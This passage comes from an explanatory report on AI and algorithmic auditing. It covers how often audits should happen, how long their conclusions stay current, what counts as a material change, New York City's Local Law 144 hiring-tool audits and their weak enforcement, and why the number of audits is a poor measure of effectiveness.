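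*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared five AI developers' stated policies on retiring models with what they did. In the only two cases that allowed a direct comparison, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their general policy was six months. None of the contracts Facchini examined promised customers that a model would stay the same.

Brundage and colleagues use "continuous" auditing mainly to mean software, such as a program that sends the same 500 prompts to a chatbot every night and alerts the auditor if the chatbot starts refusing fewer dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean people who stay at the company, like the inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at every plant. Software can detect a changed setting overnight, but it takes a person to ask an engineer why it changed, and a person cannot read every log.

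Brundage and colleagues propose basing audit frequency on how fast each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, security and release approval procedures once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger their own reviews. Software would continuously check the parts that change fastest, such as a model's settings and how people use the model.

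### Trade-offs inside a developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares four schedules for internal audits, drawing largely on practice in other industries. In those industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years.

Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance and for stable technical controls. Yearly audits are affordable and leave staff time for other work, but their findings can go out of date months before the next audit. Anthropic, for example, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth like that creates new teams that may not follow the procedures an auditor reviewed.

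Quarterly or half-yearly audits keep findings more current. They suit model testing, where results go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. But a formal audit often takes several weeks, and the same safety staff have to handle the interviews and document requests each time. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve this schedule for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents.

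A rapid review can examine an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance and takes up the time of people who may still be dealing with the problem. Continuous auditing by software finds problems soonest and requires little work from staff once it is running. However, it is expensive to build and needs skills that internal auditors often lack, and someone has to audit the software itself.

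Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often auditors carry out audits from how often they revise their audit plan. Revising the plan takes far fewer resources, mainly the chief auditor's time. They recommend making a plan at least once a year and updating it regularly, for instance every quarter. For example, if a company launches an AI agent in March that can spend customers' money, an auditor who revises the plan in April can move 40 days of work from an older chatbot to the agent without adding an audit.

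These recommendations are sensible, but Gomez and colleagues did not test any of the schedules at an AI company. Charnock and colleagues go further, arguing that frontier developers already change fast enough to justify permanent outside evaluators who report at least quarterly. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events.

### Audits per year of what?

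"Audits per year" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies what counts as an audit, what is being audited, which systems or companies are included, and what period the count covers. Suppose a company has 4 models, makes 12 releases in a year, and publishes 3 reports that it calls audits. The first assesses its procedures for approving releases. The second assesses one release of its main model against the company's safety framework. The third gives that model's scores on an outside laboratory's tests but reaches no conclusion, so it is an evaluation, not an audit.

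| What is counted | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All three reports, per company | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 a year |
| All three reports, per model | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 a year |
| All three reports, per release | 3 ÷ 12 | 0.25 per release |
| Real audits only, per company | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 a year |
| Real audits of a model, per model | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 a year |
| Real audits of a model, per release | 1 ÷ 12 | 0.08 per release |

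All six figures are correct, so the company can truthfully advertise three "audits" a year, and a critic can point out that 11 of its 12 releases had none.

The audit frequency also depends on which models or systems are counted. If the company also has two models that only its own engineers use, the frequency of real model audits falls from 0.25 to 0.17 per model per year, because the total is now six models. If each model runs in five products, the number of systems is higher still. Illinois's yearly audit requirement applies to the company, so a developer with 12 releases needs no more audits than a developer with one.

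The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. If a company published three audit reports between January and March and none in the next nine months, it could describe that first quarter as having a rate of 12 a year. Reporting the longest gap between audits as well as the average would make the nine months without a report visible.

Continuous auditing is even harder to count. If evaluators work at a company all year and publish four reports, their work could count as one audit or four. A more useful figure would be how long they usually take to examine an important change.

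An unambiguous statement might read, "In 2027, auditors judged one of the company's 12 public releases against its safety framework, and reviewed its release procedures once." This sounds less impressive than "three audits a year", but readers can tell what the auditors did.

### How often models change

Whether one audit a year is frequent depends on how fast the audited system changes. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later, according to the dates Facchini collected. From 8 October, Google redirected requests for the older model to the newer one. Gemini 3.7 Flash was therefore available for eight weeks. A rapid review takes about that long, so an auditor who started on the release date could have finished just as the model became unavailable.

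Anthropic's Claude models change quickly. On 1 July 2026 the company redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights, and on 1 September it released Fable 5.1. These changes were 62 days apart, a pace of about six a year, though two dates are too few to establish a rate. Another model, Claude Opus 5, launched on 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and Opus 5.5 was available by November.

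Older models may be easier to audit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page labels the model "legacy", which the company's *Model deprecations* page defines as receiving no more updates. An audit of Fable 5 might therefore stay accurate for longer than an audit of its successor, but it would matter less as customers move to newer models.

Release dates do not capture every change to an AI system. According to Facchini, OpenAI states that infrastructure changes it makes a few times a year can affect the output of an otherwise unchanged model. Anthropic promises that fixed versions of its models will stay the same, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. A release may also change nothing that affects an audit's conclusion, such as when a company only lowers the price.

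### How long an audit stays current

Search engines face a similar problem, because they store copies of web pages that can change at any time. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* calculates how much of the time a stored copy matches the original. The same mathematics can show how much of the time the last audit of an AI system still describes it.

Suppose material changes, meaning those large enough that the audit's conclusion may no longer hold, arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Auditors audit the system every T years. The chance that no material change has happened by time t after an audit is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval between two audits gives:

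share of time the last audit is current = (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

If an AI system undergoes six material changes a year, a yearly audit is current about 17 per cent of the time. The table compares this with more frequent audits, audits at random times, and audits whose results take a month to appear.

| Audits per year | Regular, immediate results | Random times, immediate results | Regular, results after a month |
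|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 52% | 40% | 31% |
| 12 | 79% | 67% | 48% |
| 52 | 94% | 90% | 57% |

Cho and Garcia-Molina also give the formula for random times, 1 ÷ (1 + λT), where T is now the average interval. Random visits leave some long gaps, so the last audit is out of date more often. With four audits a year, the share of time it is out of date rises by 12 percentage points. Surprise visits may still be worthwhile if the company would otherwise prepare for the auditors.

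Extra audits help less and less. Going from one audit a year to four adds 35 points, or about 12 per extra audit. Going from 12 to 52 adds 16 points, or 0.4 per extra audit, and each takes up auditors' time.

Slow reporting further limits the benefit of frequent audits. If results take a month, there is a 39 per cent chance that the system has changed before anyone reads them, so even constant auditing would give current results at most 61 per cent of the time. Four audits a year with immediate results give current results 52 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for 12 audits a year with results after a month. An auditor with slow reports should therefore speed them up before adding audits.

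Auditing after each change also works better than auditing on a fixed schedule. If each of the six changes triggers an audit and the results take a month, the latest audit is current 61 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for six evenly spaced audits with the same delay. This advantage disappears if the company does not report its changes. Auditors could do even better by finishing their work before a planned release.

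The formula supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal to match the timing of audits to the speed of change. If a company's governance changes materially once every two years, a yearly governance audit is up to date 79 per cent of the time. Models that change six times a year would need monthly audits to reach the same percentage.

Some systems change too fast for occasional audits to be much use, so an auditor can sometimes keep results more current overall by auditing slower-changing systems more often. Suppose an auditor can do four audits a year and covers two systems, one that changes twice a year and one that changes 50 times. With two audits each, the results are current 63 per cent of the time for the slower system and 4 per cent for the faster one, an average of 34 per cent. Giving all four audits to the slower system raises the average to 39 per cent. *Online Algorithms for Estimating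 Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes the same result for search engines, whose best schedule may ignore some pages that change very often.

If the faster-changing system is the more dangerous one, an auditor should not follow this result, because the average is the wrong target. It would be better to monitor that system with software and audit how the company decides on and checks its changes, since those procedures probably change more slowly.

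### What the formula leaves out

Cho and Garcia-Molina checked the assumption that changes happen at random against data from 270 websites over more than four months. This assumption fits AI companies less well, because they plan releases and often change several things at once. If a company makes all six of its yearly changes in the first week of June, an audit in mid-June stays current for almost a year, while one in late May is out of date within days.

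The formula also assumes that a single material change invalidates the whole conclusion, which is often too strict. Facchini tested this in September 2025, and again in September and October 2026, by having models decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, two of the four original models had been retired, and a third was no longer available on the platform used for the test. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its overall pattern of preferences had changed.

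Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of the basic test, including those on the newer models, but the details changed a good deal. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others, while its successor gave them only €9,000 more. The successor was also much more likely to fund them at all, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

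Facchini repeated the test only once for each 2026 model, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered. Still, a broad conclusion based on tests of several successive models may hold for longer than the figures for any one of them.

More frequent audits do not necessarily make a system safer, because an up-to-date audit can still be wrong. If an auditor misses a hidden backdoor in January and the system does not change until June, the audit is current but misleading for those five months.

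### Expiry dates and conditions

An expiry date is the simplest way to show readers when to stop relying on an audit report, and anyone can check it. But the report may become outdated before that date or remain accurate after it.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds. For example, an auditor might conclude that an AI assistant is safe for booking travel as long as it runs on the tested version, cannot spend more than $500 without approval, and cannot open email attachments. If the company lets it open attachments, the conclusion no longer applies, even if its expiry date is months away.

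Another proposal, "live certification", would flag or downgrade a certificate after a material change until an auditor has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements of its approval must apply to have the approval amended. The EU's certificates for high-risk AI have an expiry date and are also subject to a similar rule on substantial modifications.

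Conditions limit how long an audit's conclusion holds more precisely than dates do, but someone has to notice when the company breaks them. Software can check a version number or a spending limit. A condition such as "staff continue to take safety reports seriously" is much harder to check, so a conclusion that depends on it should also have an expiry date.

### What counts as a material change

Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb for materiality, such as 5 per cent of profit, and then adjust it. AI auditors have no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new certification.

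Version numbers are a poor guide to when a new audit is due because the company chooses them, and it can give a model with major new abilities a modest number or none. A threshold based on test scores is better, but each version should always be compared with the last one an auditor examined. If it is compared only with the version before, a company can avoid an audit by making small changes. For example, if a 5-point rise on a hacking test triggers an audit, ten updates of 4 points each would raise the score by 40 points without triggering one. Test scores also miss changes outside the model, such as giving it access to a bank account.

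The definition of "material" can affect the results as much as the number of audits does. If a company persuades its auditor that only two of its six yearly changes are material, its yearly audit appears to be current 43 per cent of the time instead of 17. To prevent this, auditors could set the criteria in advance, have the company log every change, and check a sample of those it classed as minor.

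A very strict definition of which changes invalidate a certificate can also do harm. If every change to a safety filter did so, engineers might put off repairing a filter that lets through bomb-making instructions. Brundage and colleagues therefore caution auditors against overreacting to changes. The rules could let a company make urgent safety repairs immediately and have the auditor review them within, say, two weeks.

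## What New York City's hiring-tool audits showed

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because employers must publish the summaries, outsiders could try to judge the law by counting the audits, and they found very few.

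### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, label or make recommendations about applicants. It covers hiring and promotion, from early screening to final decisions. But the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rule limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021).

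Suppose two employers use the same CV-scoring program to choose whom to interview. The first weights the program's score at 40 per cent, a recruiter's opinion at 30 per cent and work experience at 30 per cent. The second weights the recruiter's opinion at 40 per cent and the score at 30 per cent. The first needs a bias audit and the second probably does not, although a low score could keep an applicant from getting an interview at either one.

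Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The vendors that build the tools have no duty to get an audit, even though most employers lease tools instead of building them. A vendor can arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible if nobody does.

The published summary must include the date of the audit, where the data came from, and the results for each group. Employers post the summaries on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection of them. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

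The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although it is unclear under the law whether the city should count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

### The impact ratio

The law requires one main measurement, the impact ratio:

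impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 25 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

American employers commonly compare such ratios with 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool scores 0.625 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce them. Many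 of these "bias audits" are closer to evaluations, because an auditor who only reports the ratios has not judged the tool against any criterion.

Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate figures. In a hypothetical example from the city's rule, a tool screens 2,571 applicants. The ratio for women is 0.979 and no racial or ethnic group is below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. That ratio is based on only 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected 7. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as this one does, but they must justify the omission and still report the group's selection rate.

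For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

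### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good employees. A program that selected 40 per cent of each group at random would get a perfect score of 1. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, considers this the central issue. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. An auditor can meet all of New York's minimum requirements without checking whether a tool does this.

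The required ratios do not cover age or disability, so they would not have revealed the problem with iTutorGroup's system, which automatically rejected older applicants. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over the system.

The ratios also don't have to describe how a particular employer uses the tool. Several employers can rely on one audit of their combined data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, each on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them the tool selects 40 men and 40 women, and at the tenth it selects 40 men and 10 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.25, but all ten may publish the combined ratio of 0.925. Pooling is still useful for small employers, which would have too little data of their own to learn anything from an audit.

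*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city leaves much else to the auditor, including how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some periods or regions if the summary discloses this. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where that data came from.

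### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits in October and November 2023. After an hour's training, each student searched an employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, and this turned up two more audits.

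Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice about their use of a tool. Several had posted the same audit report as their vendor, so there were 13 different audit reports. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit.

The audits were hard to find and recognise. Students looking for one clicked through 19 pages on average, and only 31 per cent of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Most job seekers would put in less effort, so the law was doing little to help them choose where to apply.

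A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit private or posted it where the students did not look. An outsider cannot tell which of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

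The number of employers with a covered tool is therefore unknown, and so is the compliance rate. If only 18 of the 391 had a covered tool, all of them may have complied, but if 180 had one, at most a tenth did. Employers' own answers do not establish either figure, because 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also publish audits they do not need, as one posted an audit with a long explanation of why its tool was not covered.

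The study has limits too. It mainly covers professional jobs, because most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates. It also took place only months after enforcement began. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### Why the published results looked so good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors doubt that hiring tools in New York are that even-handed. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

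Auditors benefit commercially if people believe that biased tools are common. But they also see the results that employers keep private, and employers have a reason to hide bad ones. A low ratio could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that published ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed the report before their study began. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

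Selective publication can make a mixed set of tools look fair. Suppose 100 employers each have an audit, and 40 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 2 of those 40 employers publish their audits, and 20 of the other 60 do, 91 per cent of the published audits will have no ratio below 0.8, compared with 60 per cent of all the audits.

Under the 2 per cent rule, employers also left out a fifth of the ratios in the published audits because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people. Small samples produce unreliable ratios, but a group that rarely applies, or that an employer's advertisements rarely reach, could go unexamined every year.

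Even an auditor with a cooperative client may struggle to get data. The employer usually has no direct access to the vendor's system or its training data, so it cannot give the auditor either one. Auditors are also not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, for example from a name. If 700 of 1,000 applicants leave the questions about race and sex blank, the ratios describe only the other 300. The audit firm Eticas met similar problems when it built software to automate the city's audits. Its paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements, data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups among the main difficulties.

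Groves and colleagues' interviews also revealed disagreement about who is a legitimate auditor, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The city bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it does not approve auditors or test their skill. An employer could therefore hire a statistician who only calculates the ratios or a firm that also investigates why they differ, and either report could comply with the law.

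### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how well DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells such audits and may gain from stricter enforcement.

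If all 17 were real violations, DCWP missed at least 16 of them. No court has confirmed them. Some of the gap arose because DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Researchers and civil liberties campaigners had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none, and those may include the worst offenders.

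DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it had not received a significant number. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. If real callers had the same experience, DCWP heard about only one in four of their complaints.

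Many applicants would not have known they had grounds for a complaint. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never sent the required notice. Employers that disclose little are therefore less likely to attract complaints.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Mayuga had already told the council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints,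 or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Lack of resources is a fair excuse for doing few investigations, but lack of evidence is a poor one, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses many of them would see little evidence of violations even if they were common. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it.

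### Changes in 2026

DCWP has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists automated decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises clients to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

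The main duties under Local Law 144 appear unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed an audit, a published summary and a notice. More staff would help DCWP find employers that ignore these duties, but employers would still decide first whether their tools are covered.

Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group even when no one intends to discriminate. The impact ratio measures this kind of harm. Employers that kept audits private because they feared the EEOC may now have less to fear, although rejected applicants can still sue.

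Both changes could increase the number of published audits without making the tools any fairer. If employers began to publish results they had been hiding, the average published ratio would probably fall even though no tool had become worse. The count can also fall for a good reason, such as employers deciding not to use the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York because of the law. Wright and colleagues think the law's greatest effect may be to make employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them, which would mostly not show up in a search of public websites.

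They would extend the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also require employers to publish their reports in a standard format in one public collection, along with comparable figures for the selection process used for applicants who opt out of the tool. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool has little reason to opt out if the employer's human recruiters have a ratio of 0.6.

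## Why the number of audits is a weak measure of effectiveness

Counting audits is a reasonable place to start. It is easy because it requires no access to a model or a company's records, and it allows comparisons between years or countries. A count also shows whether an audit regime exists in practice. If a law requires 200 companies to publish audits and nobody can find any, something has probably gone wrong, though finding out what takes more work. The search that found 18 audits among 391 New York employers was worth doing for that reason.

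The number of audits becomes less informative as it grows. The first ten audits show that auditors exist and that companies give them access, but a rise from 100 to 200 may show only that more companies have bought cheap reports.

### From audits to repairs

An audit removes a danger directly only if the auditor examines a flawed system and finds the flaw, and the company then fixes it. For systems with one serious flaw each:

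problems fixed = flawed systems audited × detection rate × remediation rate

The number of audits does not appear in this formula. Extra audits help only if they reach more flawed systems.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 200 of them have a serious flaw. Regime A audits 500 systems whose makers volunteer. Makers who expect to pass are more likely to volunteer, so only 50 of the 500 are flawed. Regime B audits the 50 systems that a regulator considers riskiest, and 30 of those are flawed.

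| | Regime A (volunteers) | Regime B (chosen by risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 500 | 50 |
| Flawed systems audited | 50 | 30 |
| Flaws found | 10 (20%) | 24 (80%) |
| Flaws fixed | 3 (30% of those found) | about 22 (90% of those found) |

Regime A does ten times as many audits as Regime B but fixes about a seventh as many flaws. Auditing all 1,000 systems in the same way would raise the number of flaws it fixes only from 3 to 12. Improving its existing 500 audits to match Regime B's detection and remediation rates would raise it to 36, so doing more audits is useful once the audits are good.

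Regime B still leaves 178 flaws in place, and each of its audits probably costs far more. It also relies on the regulator to recognise risky systems. But even if the regulator chose 50 systems at random, about 10 would be flawed and the company would fix about 7 of them, which is still more than under Regime A.

### A regulator that doubled its inspections

These figures are invented, but a field experiment in Gujarat produced a similar result. Duflo and colleagues ran it with the same regulator as in their experiment on who pays auditors. This time they studied visits by the regulator's own inspectors rather than audits by hired firms.

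Researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to more frequent inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments. Inspectors were to visit each of the 481 plants in the first quarter of the year, with a 66 per cent chance of another visit in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

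*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reported that inspectors became more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties. Average pollution did not fall significantly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on the worst polluters. The published version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimates that half the plants ordinarily had less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could have ten. In its simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

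An AI regulator might choose less well at first, because it would have little experience judging which systems are dangerous. Even Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution at individual plants, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### What a pass is worth

Passing many audits can make a system seem safer than it is. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system is flawed after it has passed:

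chance of a flaw after a pass = flawed systems that pass ÷ all systems that pass

Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw. A buyer who knows nothing else about a system should then put the chance that it has such a flaw at 30 per cent. A shallow audit passes 95 per cent of the sound systems and 80 per cent of the flawed ones. A deep audit passes the same share of sound systems but only 10 per cent of the flawed ones.

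| Audits passed | Flawed systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shallow audit | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| Ten shallow audits with independent errors | 32 | 419 | 7% |
| Ten shallow audits with the same blind spot | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| One deep audit | 30 | 665 | 4% |

A pass from one shallow audit should barely change the buyer's mind. Ten passes are much more reassuring if the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, for instance because each auditor writes its own tests. The drawback is that 281 of the 700 sound systems would fail at least one of the ten audits. If all ten auditors use the same test questions, a system that passes the first audit will pass the other nine, so the buyer learns nothing from them.

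Even a partial overlap in auditors' blind spots can limit what repeated audits detect. Suppose half of 300 flawed systems have backdoors that none of the ten auditors can find, and each auditor independently passes 60 per cent of the systems with other flaws. A single audit still passes 80 per cent of flawed systems on average. Ten audits catch nearly all the other flaws, but all 150 systems with backdoors pass, and the chance that a system that passes all ten is flawed is still 26 per cent.

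AI auditors probably share blind spots, since they read the same research, use many of the same public tests, and often depend on documents from the same company. Repeat audits by the same firm are even weaker evidence. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts year after year before the fraud came to light, and each approval should have added little to investors' confidence because the same firm was checking the same client. A buyer offered ten certificates should ask how the auditors' methods differed.

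### Raising the count without making anything safer

Once someone rewards the number of audits, that number becomes a less reliable measure of effectiveness (Goodhart's law). Suppose an agency has 416 person-weeks of auditors' time a year. It could use them for two company-wide audits of frontier developers, at 208 person-weeks each, or for 104 audits of chatbots that give customers a shop's opening hours, at four person-weeks each. If the legislature judges the agency by its number of audits, the agency will be tempted to choose the chatbot audits. It will also want to start with companies that keep tidy records and answer questions promptly, which probably need an audit least.

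A company can increase its number of audits by splitting one audit into several. For example, a developer might replace a single audit with separate reports on its model, filters, servers and management. The auditors do no more work in total, but the company can now advertise four audits. Splitting can still make sense when each part needs a different specialist.

A company that has to buy more audits with the same budget has a stronger reason to hire cheap and lenient auditors. *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026) warns company boards about "audit mills" that sell easy assurance on data security and similar controls.

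A dispute over Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, shows why a large number of audit reports might mean little. In early 2026 a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they alleged that 493 of 494 reports on clients' security controls were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's reply that independent auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the final opinions, and that the evidence it allegedly filled in for customers was standard templates.

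If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies have been relying on reports based on little or no real testing, and a count of audits would have included all 494. Similar wording does not prove that nobody did the work, since audit reports tend to follow a set form.

### Audit washing

An audit can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot that decides which patients need urgent care. The hospital would normally test the chatbot on old cases for a month, but it skips the test because the maker has a certificate. The auditor checked only the maker's management procedures, as it disclosed on page 12 of its report. The test would have shown that the chatbot misses one heart attack in five, so the audit has made patients less safe. The formula for problems fixed can't reflect this harm because its lowest value is zero.

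Jin and colleagues call this kind of false assurance "audit washing," in which an audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Safety auditors in other industries know the problem too. Mökander notes that a safety audit reduced to box-ticking can create a false sense of security and so make accidents more likely.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to AI audit standards can be "actively harmful". It argues that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards, which the industry cannot supply by itself. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about auditing but worry that it could become a "checkbox exercise". They want funders to pay for public analysis of both the quality and the quantity of audits.

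The harm depends on people trusting the audit. If the hospital had read page 12 and run its trial anyway, the audit would have wasted some money and hurt nobody.

### Audit as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing a "ritual of verification", gave the best-known explanation of how audits can multiply without achieving much. He published it in a 1994 paper and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*. Power observed that people in Britain were increasingly using the word "audit" for checks on medicine, the environment, management and much else. These checks were modelled on audits in company finance, where investors hire auditors because they cannot watch managers themselves.

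According to Power, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's internal checks instead of its work, and organisations rearranged their work so that it could be audited. For example, a university might tell lecturers to fill in a form after every class. An auditor can confirm that the forms exist even if the teaching has not improved, so such an audit mainly provides reassurance.

Power also thought that failures rarely discredit auditing, because outsiders can seldom tell whether an audit has succeeded. The public expects more from audits than they deliver, which suits auditors, who can charge high fees, and regulators, who appear to be in control. When people become anxious, they ask for more audits. If Power is right, the number of audits could rise after a scandal that earlier audits failed to prevent.

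In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby (2007) objects that Power avoids defining an audit and so treats very different activities as the same thing. Maltby shows how far this could go by applying the argument to a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles and a school project in which children audit their snacks. Maltby also complains that Power ignores the people who would benefit from effective audits, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if auditors had warned them in time.

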